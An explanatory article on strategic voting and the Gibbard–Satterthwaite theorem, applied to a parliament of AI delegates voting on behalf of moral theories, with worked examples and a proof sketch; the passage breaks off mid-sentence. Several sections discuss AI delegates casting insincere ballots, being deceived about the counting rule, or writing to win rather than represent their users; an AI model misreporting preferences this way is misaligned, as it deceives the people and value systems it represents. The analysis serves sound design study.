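# Strategic voting and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in a parliament of AI delegates

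## What is a parliament of AI delegates, and how does it decide?

A parliament of AI delegates is a proposed way for an AI to act when the value systems it should respect disagree. The AI runs several delegates, each acting for one value system, such as a version of utilitarianism, a religious ethic, or the priorities of one group of people the AI serves. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the AI carries out the winning option. A standing parliament repeats this process as decisions come up, instead of settling everything in one session.

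A parliament of AI delegates needs a voting rule. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, with three or more possible outcomes, every deterministic voting rule except dictatorship sometimes lets a voter get an outcome they prefer by misstating their preferences. How much this matters depends a good deal on what the delegates are. The idea of such a parliament began with purely hypothetical delegates.

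### From moral uncertainty to a parliament

The idea of a parliament of delegates comes from work on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when one does not know which moral theory is correct. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about joint work with his fellow philosopher Toby Ord, proposed that a person assign each theory a probability and imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to that probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues, then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Bostrom offered this as a metaphor that gets things "roughly right", and admitted that it left much open.

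His example was a person who gives 10% probability to total utilitarianism (the view that one should maximise total happiness) and 90% to egoism. The parliament would mostly favour the person's own satisfaction. But the utilitarian delegates could give way on the many questions that matter little to them in return for support on the few that matter most. The person might then donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

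A group with a tenth of the seats can get results there only by bargaining, because it wins nothing in a straight majority vote. Bargaining also requires more than one question to decide. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, invited readers to formalise the model, and a commenter replied with a case involving one decision and two theories. Under one theory, option A is vastly worse than option B. Under the other, which is slightly more probable, A is a tiny bit better. A wins because the losing side has nothing to trade.

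Newberry and Ord (2021) gave the first full statement of the proposal in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their parliament, each moral theory gets one delegate for every percentage point of credence, the degree of belief a person has in it. Before a vote, the delegates may trade support across motions, propose new options, or agree on a compromise. Newberry and Ord favour what they call proportional chances voting, a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

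Newberry and Ord also ask how often the parliament should sit. A single session covering every choice of a lifetime would allow every possible trade, but nobody could work out its result. Separate sessions are manageable, but delegates then cannot concede a minor matter in one session to get their way on a major one in another. The parliament can end up with a series of decisions that every theory likes less than some other series. Newberry and Ord settle for common sense and convene the parliament when the moral stakes are non-trivial. A standing parliament is another way to allow trades across sessions, since the same delegates return and can remember who gave way to whom.

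Instead of giving an AI such a parliament, its designers could merge the value systems once into a single goal, usually by scoring every outcome on each system, weighting the scores by credence and maximising the total. This requires a common unit for the scores, which moral theories do not supply, and a theory with enormous stakes can dominate the total even at a tiny credence. In a parliament, that theory would have only its few seats. Newberry and Ord add that maximising a weighted total tends to favour extreme options. If each of two theories strongly favours an option that is barely conscionable under the other, this method will select one of those two options under nearly any weights, even when a middle option would be acceptable to both. The section *Moral Uncertainty* in the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* argues that, compared with hard-coded values, a parliament could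 adapt as values change and leave a record of how the AI reached its decision.

### A dinner for one hundred delegates

In Newberry and Ord's test case, Kira must order pork pie, linguine with clams, or lentil curry, and she divides her credence among four moral views. On Human Welfare (40%), only human well-being counts. On Vertebrate Welfare (30%), the well-being of pigs counts too, while that of clams is negligible. On Animal Welfare (10%), the well-being of clams also counts. No Pork (20%) is an absolute ban on eating pork. Her parliament has 100 delegates, one for each percentage point of credence.

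| Bloc | Seats | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40 | pork pie | linguine | lentil curry |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | linguine | lentil curry | pork pie |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | lentil curry | linguine | pork pie |
| No Pork | 20 | lentil curry | linguine | pork pie |

A bloc here means all the delegates of one value system. They vote together, so a bloc counts as one voter whose weight is its number of seats. The four rankings make up the profile, the list of all voters' preferences in one decision.

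Some of the rankings in this table are not in the original case. Newberry and Ord say which meals each view permits, but they give a complete order only for Human Welfare, which ranks the pork pie best for Kira, then the linguine, then the curry. Vertebrate Welfare permits only the linguine, and ranking the curry above the pork pie fits their remark that its delegates would sternly oppose the pie. Animal Welfare permits only the curry. Its delegates would object strongly to both other meals, so ranking the linguine above the pork pie is an assumption. No Pork permits both the linguine and the curry, so ranking the curry first is also an assumption.

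### Five ways to count the same votes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines the main voting rules. Under plurality rule, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Kira's 100 delegates cast 40 votes for pork pie, 30 for linguine and 30 for lentil curry, so she eats the pie, even though the other 60 delegates rank it last.

The Borda count uses each delegate's whole ranking. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one point and a last place zero. Linguine gets 130 points, lentil curry 90 and pork pie 80. The three smaller blocs give linguine and curry 90 points each, so linguine wins because of the 40 second places it gets from the Human Welfare bloc.

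Approval voting lets each voter mark as many options as they like, and the option with the most marks wins. A voter's ranking does not determine how many options they mark. If every bloc marks exactly the meals its view permits, linguine gets 50 marks, pork pie 40 and lentil curry 30.

Pairwise majority voting compares the options two at a time. Linguine beats pork pie by 60 to 40 and lentil curry by 70 to 30. An option that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner. Some sets of rankings have no Condorcet winner. If three equal blocs rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Any pairwise rule therefore also needs a way to handle such cycles.

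Instant runoff also starts from rankings. If no option has a majority of first places, it drops the option with the fewest and passes those votes to each supporter's next choice. In Kira's parliament, the winner depends on the tie-break rule, because linguine and lentil curry tie for fewest at 30 each. The encyclopedia's version drops both, and the pie wins. If the rule drops only the curry, linguine wins by 60 to 40, and if it drops only the linguine, the curry wins by the same margin.

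Newberry and Ord expect their own procedure to produce yet another result. They think the delegates would most plausibly bargain their way to the lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. The table doesn't show this because it ranks the options without recording how strongly the delegates prefer one to another. Delegates can make a deal when the strength of their preferences differs, and here the Vertebrate Welfare delegates lose little by moving from linguine to curry, while the Animal Welfare delegates gain a lot.

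All of these counts assume sincere votes, meaning ballots that match the voters' real preferences. A voter can also vote strategically, choosing a ballot for its effect on the outcome, given how they expect everybody else to vote. Sometimes the sincere ballot is also the best strategic choice. Under plurality, for example, the Human Welfare bloc can do no better than vote for the pork pie, its real favourite. But if the No Pork bloc's 20 delegates vote for linguine instead of lentil curry, linguine beats the pie by 50 votes to 40, and they get their second choice instead of the one meal they think is forbidden. Such a ballot is a manipulation, meaning an insincere ballot that gets the voter a better outcome than the sincere one would, with all other ballots unchanged.

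### Imagined delegates and running delegates

In the philosophical version, the philosopher decides whether the No Pork delegates would do that. Kira only reasons about what her delegates would decide, without running them, so she can give them any character that makes the reasoning come out well.

Writers on the moral parliament use this freedom openly. Bostrom has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle the vote, when in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord grant that real parliamentarians would eventually see through the trick, but reply that in a moral parliament "we are free to stipulate their ignorance". They add in a footnote that one could sidestep other voting problems in the same way, such as the incentive to misrepresent preferences that Gibbard and Satterthwaite identified. They also recast rival accounts of moral uncertainty as parliaments.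 Choosing the option most likely to be permissible becomes approval voting, and maximising a credence-weighted score becomes score voting, in which each voter grades every option. Both versions forbid strategic voting and deal-making. In a comment reproduced in the LessWrong post, Bostrom also wanted to rule out blackmail among the delegates, but conceded that he had not fully specified the ban.

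MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, avoid strategic voting in another way. They treat choice under moral uncertainty as a vote among theories, weighted by the decision-maker's credence in each. Voting theorists often favour rules that elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, partly because voters seldom gain by lying under such rules. MacAskill and his co-authors give this advantage no weight, arguing that a theory cannot lie about its ranking because the decision-maker already knows it. They reject these rules because raising one's credence in a theory can make the result worse according to that theory, and they recommend the Borda count instead.

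The argument is sound for one person weighing theories on paper, because that person reads each ranking directly from the theory. When a separate agent votes on a theory's behalf, its ballot can differ from the theory's ranking, a possibility that MacAskill and colleagues had ruled out. The builder of a parliament can instruct or train a delegate to vote sincerely but cannot make it sincere by definition, and a delegate that remembers past votes may also work out how the parliament really decides. Resistance to strategic voting is therefore once again a desirable property in a voting rule, and the case for Borda has to be made again.

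Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler show how easily the old stipulation carries over into software design. They propose "Automated Parliaments" whose delegates, one for each moral theory, are language models (programs that produce text). They write that these delegates "believe" that a vote-weighted lottery chooses the answer, but a credence-weighted sum of scores actually determines it. Each delegate consists of three models. A generator drafts an answer, a modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores the results between 0 and 1. The modifier earns a reward when its version wins, while the evaluator learns from scores that people assigned in advance, and only this separation in the design keeps the scoring honest.

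Their experiment tested only the evaluator. Three chatbots saw 40 answers to moral questions that people had scored, then scored 20 new ones, and their error was 57.3% lower than that of chatbots asked for a single score without examples. So a model can learn to imitate the scores people would give on behalf of a theory. The experiment did not test whether a model would still give those scores when inflating one could win the vote.

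People have already begun to use AI agents to represent them in collective decisions. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user's agent interviews the user, keeps a written memory of their views, and joins open debates on a schedule without asking the user again. In each debate, the agent writes an opinion, may propose a statement for the group to adopt, and ranks all the proposed statements. The platform picks the winner by the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and has a procedure for resolving cycles. At the time of writing, it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Habermolt is not a moral parliament, because its agents represent people and do not trade votes across questions. Its debates stay open, and the platform recounts the rankings whenever somebody changes one.

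Habermolt's clearest fault so far is that agents writing from memory produced more similar opinions than agents that had just interviewed their users on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same words. This suggests that the underlying model's habits came through in place of the users' views, which is a separate problem from strategic voting. Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site ever revised one. A delegate for Vertebrate Welfare could also fall back on the model's habits, and it has no user who could notice.

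The builders also worried about strategy, because an agent that both writes and ranks statements might write to win rather than to represent. Low and colleagues compared the live system with nine other ways of producing a group statement, over ten debates, with two language models as judges. The judges rated the live system's statements the most representative, which counts against the worry. But they assessed how well the winning statement fitted each agent's profile and opinion, and a statement can fit well even if agents rank insincerely. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys accept that people can game the voting rule, either by sending several agents or by pushing one agent towards a more extreme position than their own. They call for game-theoretic work on how exploitable different voting rules are.

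## Why does no voting rule make sincere voting always best?

### Two rules, one dinner

Under plurality, sincere votes split 40 for the pork pie, 30 for the linguine and 30 for the lentil curry, so the pie wins. Vertebrate Welfare can prevent this, as No Pork can. If the 30 Vertebrate Welfare delegates vote for the curry, it beats the pie by 60 to 40, and the bloc gets its second choice instead of its last. Animal Welfare can't be sure of stopping the pie, because its ten votes would only raise the linguine to a 40–40 tie, which the tie-break would decide.

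The Borda count, which gave the linguine 130 points, the curry 90 and the pie 80, looks much safer, because no single bloc can get a better result by changing its ballot. Vertebrate Welfare already has its favourite. Human Welfare would prefer the pie, but its 40 delegates already give the pie the maximum two points each, and nobody else gives it any. If they move the linguine to last place, it falls to 90, the curry rises to 130, and Kira eats the dish they like least.

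Animal Welfare and No Pork both want the curry, and both could try what voting theorists call burying, which means ranking a strong rival last, below options the voter likes even less. If only Animal Welfare buries the linguine, the linguine still wins, with 120 points against 90 each for the pie and the curry. If only No Pork does it, the linguine wins with 110 against the pie's 100 and the curry's 90. If both do it, the linguine drops to 100 and the pie, the dish both blocs like least, wins with 110.

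Kira's problem returns under the Borda count if one bloc's ranking changes. Suppose the 30 Vertebrate Welfare delegates ranked the pie second and the curry last. That is an odd ranking for delegates who care about pigs, but a standing parliament votes on many menus, and its rule has to handle whatever rankings they produce. Sincere ballots now give the linguine 130 points, the pie 110 and the curry 60. Human Welfare can bury the linguine by ranking it last instead of second, and this time its favourite, the pie, wins with 110 points to the curry's 100 and the linguine's 90.

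Macmillan's *The Manipulability of Voting Systems* recounts that when a colleague told the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda how easily voters could manipulate the Borda count, he replied that his scheme was "only intended for honest men". Later theorists wondered whether a better scheme could work without relying on voters' honesty. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, traces the negative answer to Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson, who wrote in 1961 that such a scheme seemed unlikely to exist but proved something close to this only for a limited class of rules. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system without an element of chance can be manipulated, and Satterthwaite published his own proof in 1975.

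### The conditions

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that accept any ranking of the options from any voter, always return exactly one winner, and leave nothing to chance. If at least three options can win, then either the rule is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite among them always wins, or it is not strategy-proof, meaning that some voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

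The theorem does not require the rule to be fair, so it still applies when a rule weights voters unequally or gives one option an advantage in the count.

The theorem's threshold of three options counts only those that can win, however many are on the ballot. With only two such options, majority voting is strategy-proof, since a vote against one's favourite can only help the other option. The online walkthrough *The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* gives another example, a rule that elects whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Nobody can manipulate this rule, but it would give Kira lentil curry every night whatever her delegates wanted.

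Most voting rules in use can end in a tie, so the theorem, which assumes a single winner, covers them only once a fixed tie-break is added. John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz later proved a related result for rules that allow ties. Suppose there are at least three options, and the rule treats all voters alike, lets every option win, and does not always include every voter's favourite among the winners. Then an insincere ballot will sometimes benefit either a voter who judges a tied set by its best member or one who judges it by its worst.

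The theorem does not cover voting rules that use chance, which is why Gibbard wrote a separate paper about them. It also does not cover parliaments whose delegates can hold only certain kinds of ranking.

### A proof

Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, gave a short proof that uses only comparisons of how voters rank the alternatives. The proof starts from a strategy-proof rule that meets all the conditions and shows that one of the voters is a dictator.

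The argument needs two facts about such a rule. The first is monotonicity, which means that if X wins and some voters then change their ballots without moving any option from below X to above it, X still wins.

Suppose one voter makes such a change and the winner switches from X to Y. The voter's old ranking must place X above Y, because otherwise someone who really held that ranking could submit the new one and get Y, which they prefer. Nothing has moved above X, so the new ranking also places X above Y. But then someone who really held the new ranking could submit the old one and get X, which they prefer. A strategy-proof rule allows neither gain, so the winner cannot switch. If several voters change their ballots, the same reasoning applies to each in turn.

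Plurality fails this test at Kira's dinner. Vertebrate Welfare ranks the pie last on both its sincere and insincere ballots. The insincere ballot swaps only the two dishes above the pie, but that swap makes the pie lose.

The proof twice uses a consequence of monotonicity. If X is winning and some voters swap X with Y, its immediate neighbour on their ballots, the new winner must be either X or Y. If some other option Z won after the swap, Z would also have won before it, because swapping back puts nothing new above Z.

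The other fact is unanimity: if every voter ranks X first, X wins. Since X can win, it wins at some profile. Move X to the top of every ballot there. Nothing has moved above X, so X still wins. Now shuffle the options below X in any way at all, and X wins again for the same reason. (Options that can never win drop out of the argument. A switch of winner involves only options that can win, so the voters may place the others wherever they like without effect.)

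Let X and Y be any two options that can win, and suppose every voter ranks X first and Y last. By unanimity, X wins. Now suppose the voters, one at a time, raise Y step by step to the top of their ballots. While Y climbs through the options below X, the winner doesn't change. When Y passes X, the winner either stays X or becomes Y. Once every voter has raised Y to the top, Y must win by unanimity, so the winner switches from X to Y at some voter. We call this voter the pivot.

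The rest of the proof rearranges the other voters' ballots until X has as little support as possible, showing at each stage that X still wins if the pivot ranks it first. The table lists each ballot from best to worst, with dots for the remaining options. "Earlier" voters raised Y before the pivot did, and "later" voters had not yet raised it.

| Profile | Earlier voters | Pivot | Later voters | Winner |
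|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | Y, X, … | X, Y, … | X, …, Y | X |
| After the switch | Y, X, … | Y, X, … | X, …, Y | Y |
| X lowered | Y, …, X | X, Y, … | …, X, Y | X |
| Z brought in | …, Z, Y, X | X, Z, Y, … | …, Z, X, Y | X |
| X last for all but the pivot | …, Z, Y, X | X, Z, Y, … | …, Z, Y, X | X |

Two rows record how the pivot was found. The row "X lowered" starts from the profile just after the switch, where Y wins. The earlier voters drop X to the bottom, and the later voters drop it to just above Y. Nothing has moved above Y on any ballot, so Y still wins. The pivot then puts X back above Y. This only swaps two neighbours, so the winner is X or Y. If it were Y, the other voters could lift X back to its old places without moving anything above Y, and Y would win the profile before the switch. But X won that profile, so X wins here.

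The next step brings in Z, a third option that can win. In the row "Z brought in", the voters have rearranged the other options, but no voter has moved an option above X that wasn't already there. The earlier voters had X at the bottom, so everything was already above it. The pivot keeps X on top, and the later voters keep Y below X and everything else above it. By monotonicity, X still wins.

For the last row, the later voters swap X and Y at the bottom of their ballots. The winner is again X or Y, but it cannot be Y because every voter now ranks Z above Y. If Y won, every voter could move Z to the top of the ballot without putting anything new above Y, so Y would still win. But with Z at the top of every ballot, unanimity makes Z the winner. So X wins, although every voter except the pivot ranks it last.

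From this profile, the voters can reach any profile in which the pivot ranks X first without moving any option from below X to above it, because every other voter already ranks X last. So X wins whenever the pivot ranks it first, however the others vote.

The same argument applies to every option that can win, so each has a voter who can impose it by ranking it first. This must be the same voter for every option, because if different voters could impose X and Z, a profile in which each ranked their option first would have two winners. So one voter's favourite always wins, which makes that voter a dictator and completes the proof.

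With only two options there is no Z, and the argument stops at the row "X lowered".

Applying the same steps to plurality shows where an ordinary rule fails. The four blocs take turns in the order of their table, with the linguine as X, the pie as Y and the curry as Z. After Human Welfare raises the pie, the linguine still leads by 60 to 40. When Vertebrate Welfare raises it too, the pie leads by 70 to 30, so Vertebrate Welfare is the pivot. Vertebrate Welfare then returns to its old ballot of linguine, pie, curry, while the other blocs lower the linguine. Human Welfare now ranks pie, curry, linguine, and the two smallest blocs rank curry, linguine, pie. Under a strategy-proof rule the linguine would still win. Under plurality the pie wins with 40 votes, to 30 each for the linguine and the curry, and No Pork would gain by voting for the linguine instead of the curry.

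### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's older impossibility theorem concerns rules that combine voters' rankings into a group ranking. Arrow required that the group rank X above Y whenever every voter does, and that the group's order of X and Y depend only on how voters order those two. With three or more options, only a dictatorship meets both requirements. Reny printed proofs of Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in parallel columns, and they match step for step. Gibbard's original proof used Arrow's theorem directly. It compares two options under a strategy-proof rule by moving both to the top of every ballot and seeing which one wins. These comparisons form a group ranking that meets Arrow's requirements, so the ranking has a dictator, and that voter also dictates the voting rule.

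*Social Choice Theory in HOL* (Nipkow 2009) writes out this kind of derivation in a formal language so that a computer can check every step, and discusses gaps in the published literature. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow 2026) provides up-to-date versions of the checked files. *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root* (Barberà, Moreno and Nicolò) derives both Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from a single principle.

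### Scores, budgets and rounds

The voters in the proof submit rankings. Kira's delegates might instead score each dish out of ten, spread a budget of 100 points over a month of motions, or bargain for an hour and then vote in rounds. One might hope a richer procedure would remove the incentive to vote strategically.

Gibbard's 1973 paper proved a result about game forms, which are procedures where each participant picks a strategy and the strategies together determine the outcome. A strategy can be a whole contingency plan, such as "vote for the curry in round one, and if the pie survives, switch to the linguine", so the result covers procedures with any number of rounds. A strategy is dominant for a participant if it serves them at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do. Gibbard proved that if a game form has at least three possible outcomes, and every participant has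 a dominant strategy however they rank those outcomes, then one participant can force any outcome they like.

Under approval voting, a delegate may have no dominant strategy, meaning no ballot that is best however the others vote. Vertebrate Welfare ranks linguine first, then curry, then pie. Suppose Human Welfare marks only the pie and Animal Welfare only the curry. If No Pork also marks only the curry, Vertebrate Welfare should mark both the linguine and the curry. The curry then wins with 60 marks, whereas marking the linguine alone would let the pie win with 40. But if No Pork marks both dishes it permits, the linguine and the curry, Vertebrate Welfare should mark the linguine alone. The linguine then wins with 50 marks, whereas marking the curry too would make the curry win, 60 to 50.

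Both ballots fit the bloc's real ranking and differ only in where the bloc draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable, so neither is a lie. Vlek points out that a game form does not specify which strategy is honest, so manipulation has no meaning until someone adds that information. For procedures in general, then, the theorem means that at least one delegate will sometimes have to predict what the others will do before it can tell which action serves its value system best.

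The result follows from the theorem about voting rules. Suppose that in some game form everyone has a dominant strategy for every ranking. We can then construct a voting rule that takes each participant's ranking, plays their dominant strategy for it, and selects the resulting outcome. This rule is strategy-proof, because submitting a false ranking can only replace a participant's dominant strategy with another, which can't give them a better outcome.

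The machine can also produce every outcome that the game form can. Suppose some strategies lead to an outcome X, and suppose everyone ranks X first. We can replace the strategies one at a time with the dominant ones. Each person who switches does at least as well as before, and since they rank X first, the outcome must still be X. The machine therefore has at least three possible winners, and by the theorem it has a dictator.

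The machine's dictator can also force outcomes in the original procedure. Suppose the dictator plays their dominant strategy for a ranking with X on top, but the others find strategies that lead to Y. If the others all rank Y first, replacing their strategies one by one with their dominant ones leaves the outcome at Y. The machine would then return Y when its dictator ranked X first, which is impossible.

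Gibbard's result also applies to a standing parliament as a whole if delegates can rank its possible histories in any way at all. In a parliament with a fixed number of sittings, the entire history, from the first decision to the last, can be treated as a single outcome. A delegate's strategy is then its plan for every sitting, including how it will respond to what the others have done. Recording every ballot and discounting those that look out of character would not avoid the result, because the parliament would still be a game form, with longer strategies.

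Restricting every vote to two options does not make sincere voting always best either, as long as delegates can care about combinations. Suppose the parliament chooses between linguine and curry by majority on each of two evenings. Each vote is strategy-proof on its own, but together they have four possible outcomes, and a bloc may prefer one of each dish to the same dish twice. If tonight's vote is close, that bloc should vote for curry when the others are set on linguine tomorrow, and vice versa.

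So repetition alone doesn't get around Gibbard's theorem. It helps only when delegates' preferences over histories have some regular structure, for instance if each evening counts separately, or when the designers settle for less than dominance. They could require only that a delegate do best by voting sincerely given what it expects the others to do, which Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule out.

### Blocs, seats and dictators

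In the proof, a voter is anything that submits one ranking. Kira's four blocs are therefore four voters, and their seat counts are part of the rule that turns the four rankings into a winner. The proof doesn't depend on how many seats each bloc has, so the theorem holds however the hundred seats are divided.

Splitting the blocs into a hundred independent delegates would not help. Demuynck's *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026) presents a proof that starts with two voters and adds more. One step merges two voters into one who casts both ballots, and the merged rule is strategy-proof if the original was. Suppose two delegates with the same preferences switch, one after the other, to the same insincere ballot. Under a strategy-proof rule, neither switch can improve the outcome by their real preferences, so the two together can't either. The same argument applies to a bloc of 30. Therefore,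 if a bloc can gain by an insincere ballot, one of its delegates could gain alone for some combination of the other delegates' ballots.

Seat shares can determine whether a voting rule is dictatorial. If Kira's credence in Human Welfare were 51%, its 51 delegates would win every plurality vote. No other bloc could change the result by voting insincerely, and Human Welfare would have no reason to, so plurality would be strategy-proof. It would also be a dictatorship in the theorem's sense. Newberry and Ord use a similar phrase, "dictatorship by majority", in arguing against plurality for a moral parliament.

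Under the Borda count, Human Welfare can lose with the same 51 seats if it votes sincerely. If it ranks pie, linguine, curry and the other 49 delegates rank linguine, curry, pie, the linguine wins with 149 points to the pie's 102. If Human Welfare instead buries the linguine by ranking it last, the pie wins with 102 points, against 100 for the curry and 98 for the linguine. Borda therefore protects the minority from the majority only if the majority votes sincerely.

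Kira could also have a dictator even if no bloc held a majority. Under My Favourite Theory, a person follows the moral theory in which they have the most credence. Newberry and Ord recast this as a parliament whose largest party has absolute power. The rule is strategy-proof, and under it Kira would eat the pie. They object that the dictator depends on how one counts theories. Someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism would have to follow egoism if they divided utilitarianism into ten versions at 9% each. The only strategy-proof rules of this kind therefore give all power to one bloc, and an arbitrary choice about where to divide value systems may decide which bloc that is.

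The theorem applies to the parliament's decisions but, as Slinko and White point out in *Proportional Representation and Strategic Voters*, not directly to the allotment of seats. An election by proportional representation produces a mixture of parties instead of a single winner, and voters can compare mixtures in many ways. Slinko and White found that voters who care only about the number of seats have no incentive to vote insincerely if there is no minimum share for entering parliament and rounding has no effect. Voters who care about power sometimes do, because a party may gain little by going from 47% to 49% of the seats but can govern alone with 51%. Kira's credences fix the seats in her parliament, so this problem does not arise there, but it would if an AI's users voted on how many seats each value system should have.

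### What the theorem leaves open

Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that some voter can gain by voting insincerely at some profile. People often overstate this as "every voter has an incentive to lie" or "honest voting is impossible". At Kira's dinner, no bloc can gain under the Borda count. Under plurality three of the blocs might, but Human Welfare, the largest, cannot. A rule counts as manipulable even if the profiles where someone can gain almost never occur, and the proof doesn't show how common they are.

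The theorem also assumes nothing about what voters know. A delegate that cannot see the other ballots may miss a chance to gain from a strategic vote, or misjudge what that vote would achieve. Suppose all three smaller blocs try to save Kira from the pie at once, each casting the vote that looks best if the others don't change theirs. Vertebrate Welfare moves to the curry, while Animal Welfare and No Pork move to the linguine. The count is again 40, 30 and 30, and Kira eats the pie.

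Vlek lists three reasons why people may not manipulate a vote even when they could: ignorance, integrity and stupidity. Quoting the philosopher Robert Simon, she calls the ignorance and stupidity "just the ordinary conditions of human existence". They may not be ordinary among AI delegates, which can search through ballots quickly and may have a long record of how the other blocs vote. A builder may succeed in training delegates to have the integrity to vote sincerely even when that means losing the vote. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but the builder cannot rely on the voting rule to make them sincere.

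Insincere votes can improve or worsen the outcome, and the theorem does not imply that they do harm. When the No Pork bloc votes for the linguine under plurality, Kira gets the Condorcet winner instead of a dish that loses head-to-head to both of the others. In the altered Borda profile, where Vertebrate Welfare ranks the pie second, the linguine is again the Condorcet winner, but Human Welfare's burying replaces it with the pie, which 60 delegates like less.

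Charles Dodgson, the mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, worried that voters tend to make an election "more of a game of skill" than a measure of what the electors want, in a passage quoted by Macmillan. In a parliament of AI delegates, if the agent acting for one value system predicts ballots better than the agent acting for another, the first system will win more often than its seats warrant.

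## Which voting rules escape the theorem, and at what cost?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that choose among three or more options, accept any ranking and use no randomness. A parliament that gives up any one of these conditions can have a strategy-proof rule without a dictator, but it often loses something it was meant to provide, such as room to compromise.

### Two options at a time

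With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is also the only two-option procedure that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, works for every combination of preferences, and responds in the right direction when a voter changes their mind (McLean 2019, *Precursors to Public Choice*). A parliament might therefore try to break every decision into two-way votes, first between two dishes and then between the winner and the third.

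Each of these votes is strategy-proof on its own, but the chain is not. Suppose Kira's parliament chooses first between the linguine and the pork pie, then between the winner and the lentil curry. If all blocs vote sincerely, the linguine beats the pie 60 to 40 and then the curry 70 to 30. But No Pork can get its favourite, the curry, by voting for the pie in the first round. Its 20 votes would make the pie win 60 to 40, and the curry would then beat the pie 60 to 40.

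Human Welfare may anticipate this. If the pie wins the first round, the curry wins in the end. Human Welfare likes the curry least, so its 40 delegates should vote against the pie, their own favourite. If every bloc looks one round ahead, the linguine wins the first vote by 70 to 30, and only Vertebrate Welfare votes for the dish it prefers of the two.

Robin Farquharson, who with Michael Dummett had doubted that a manipulation-proof scheme existed, illustrated this kind of reasoning with a case from ancient Rome. The consul Afranius Dexter died violently in 105 CE, and nobody knew whether his household had murdered him or killed him on his own orders. The Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen (former slaves). In a letter translated on the website Roman Letters, the senator Pliny the Younger describes proposing acquittal while others proposed banishment or death. The supporters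 of banishment and death sat together, ready to defeat acquittal first and settle their own difference later. Pliny insisted on counting the three parties separately. The leader of the death party then withdrew his proposal and joined the banishment party with his followers.

Pliny gives no numbers. In the translation, the acquitters outnumber the other two parties combined, which would have made the withdrawal pointless. Whitton (2010), in *Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, concludes that the acquitters outnumbered the death party but not both parties combined, and that banishment won. Whitton illustrates this with 45% for acquittal, 25% for banishment and 30% for death. On those figures, Pliny wanted a plurality vote because he would have won it if everyone had voted sincerely, but the death party beat him by switching to banishment, the same move that No Pork can make at Kira's dinner.

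Two-way votes would not have ended the strategic voting. Suppose the Senate had first chosen between banishment and death, and then between the winner and acquittal. Pliny remarks that banishment is closer to acquittal than to execution, so assume that the banishers preferred acquittal to death and that the other two parties both ranked banishment second. If everyone had voted sincerely, banishment would have beaten death by 70 to 30 and then acquittal by 55 to 45. But if Pliny's party had voted for death in the first round, death would have won that round with 75% and then lost to acquittal by 70 to 30. The death party could have prevented this only by voting for banishment in the first round. As McLean puts it, banishment won once the manipulation and the counter-manipulation had cancelled out.

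Somebody also has to choose the order of the votes. If the options form a cycle, in which each loses to one of the others, the one that enters last always wins. Newberry and Ord concede that a moral parliament can produce such cycles and call this a major theoretical defect. A parliament that kept strictly to two options would also have to stop delegates from proposing a third, which is often the compromise.

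### Options along a line

The theorem also assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. This assumption doesn't hold if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. By Duncan Black's median voter theorem, the middle voter's favourite then wins a majority vote against any other option.

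The median rule uses this directly. Each delegate names one option, the rule orders the delegates by the options they named, and the middle delegate's option wins. (With 100 delegates, the designers must decide beforehand whether the 50th or the 51st counts as the middle.) If a delegate's favourite lies to the left of the winner, naming a different option on the left changes nothing, and naming the winner or anything to its right can only leave the result the same or move it further from the favourite. Lying therefore never helps a delegate, and it never helps a bloc either, since all its delegates have the same favourite.

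Kira's delegates happen to fit on a line that runs from the pie through the linguine to the curry. With 40 delegates at the pie, 30 at the linguine and 30 at the curry, both middle delegates are at the linguine, so it wins. No bloc can gain by naming another dish. This is still true if Vertebrate Welfare ranks the pie second, the change that let Human Welfare manipulate the Borda count.

But the fit depends on the assumption that Animal Welfare prefers the linguine to the pie. A plate of clams may require killing a dozen animals, while a pie uses a small part of one pig. If Animal Welfare counts deaths, it will rank the linguine last, and every dish will then be some bloc's last choice. If preferences fit a line, the middle of three options is nobody's last choice, so no ordering of the dishes fits all four blocs. If Animal Welfare also had one more seat, taken from No Pork, it could name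 the pork pie, putting 51 delegates there, and get its second choice instead of the linguine.

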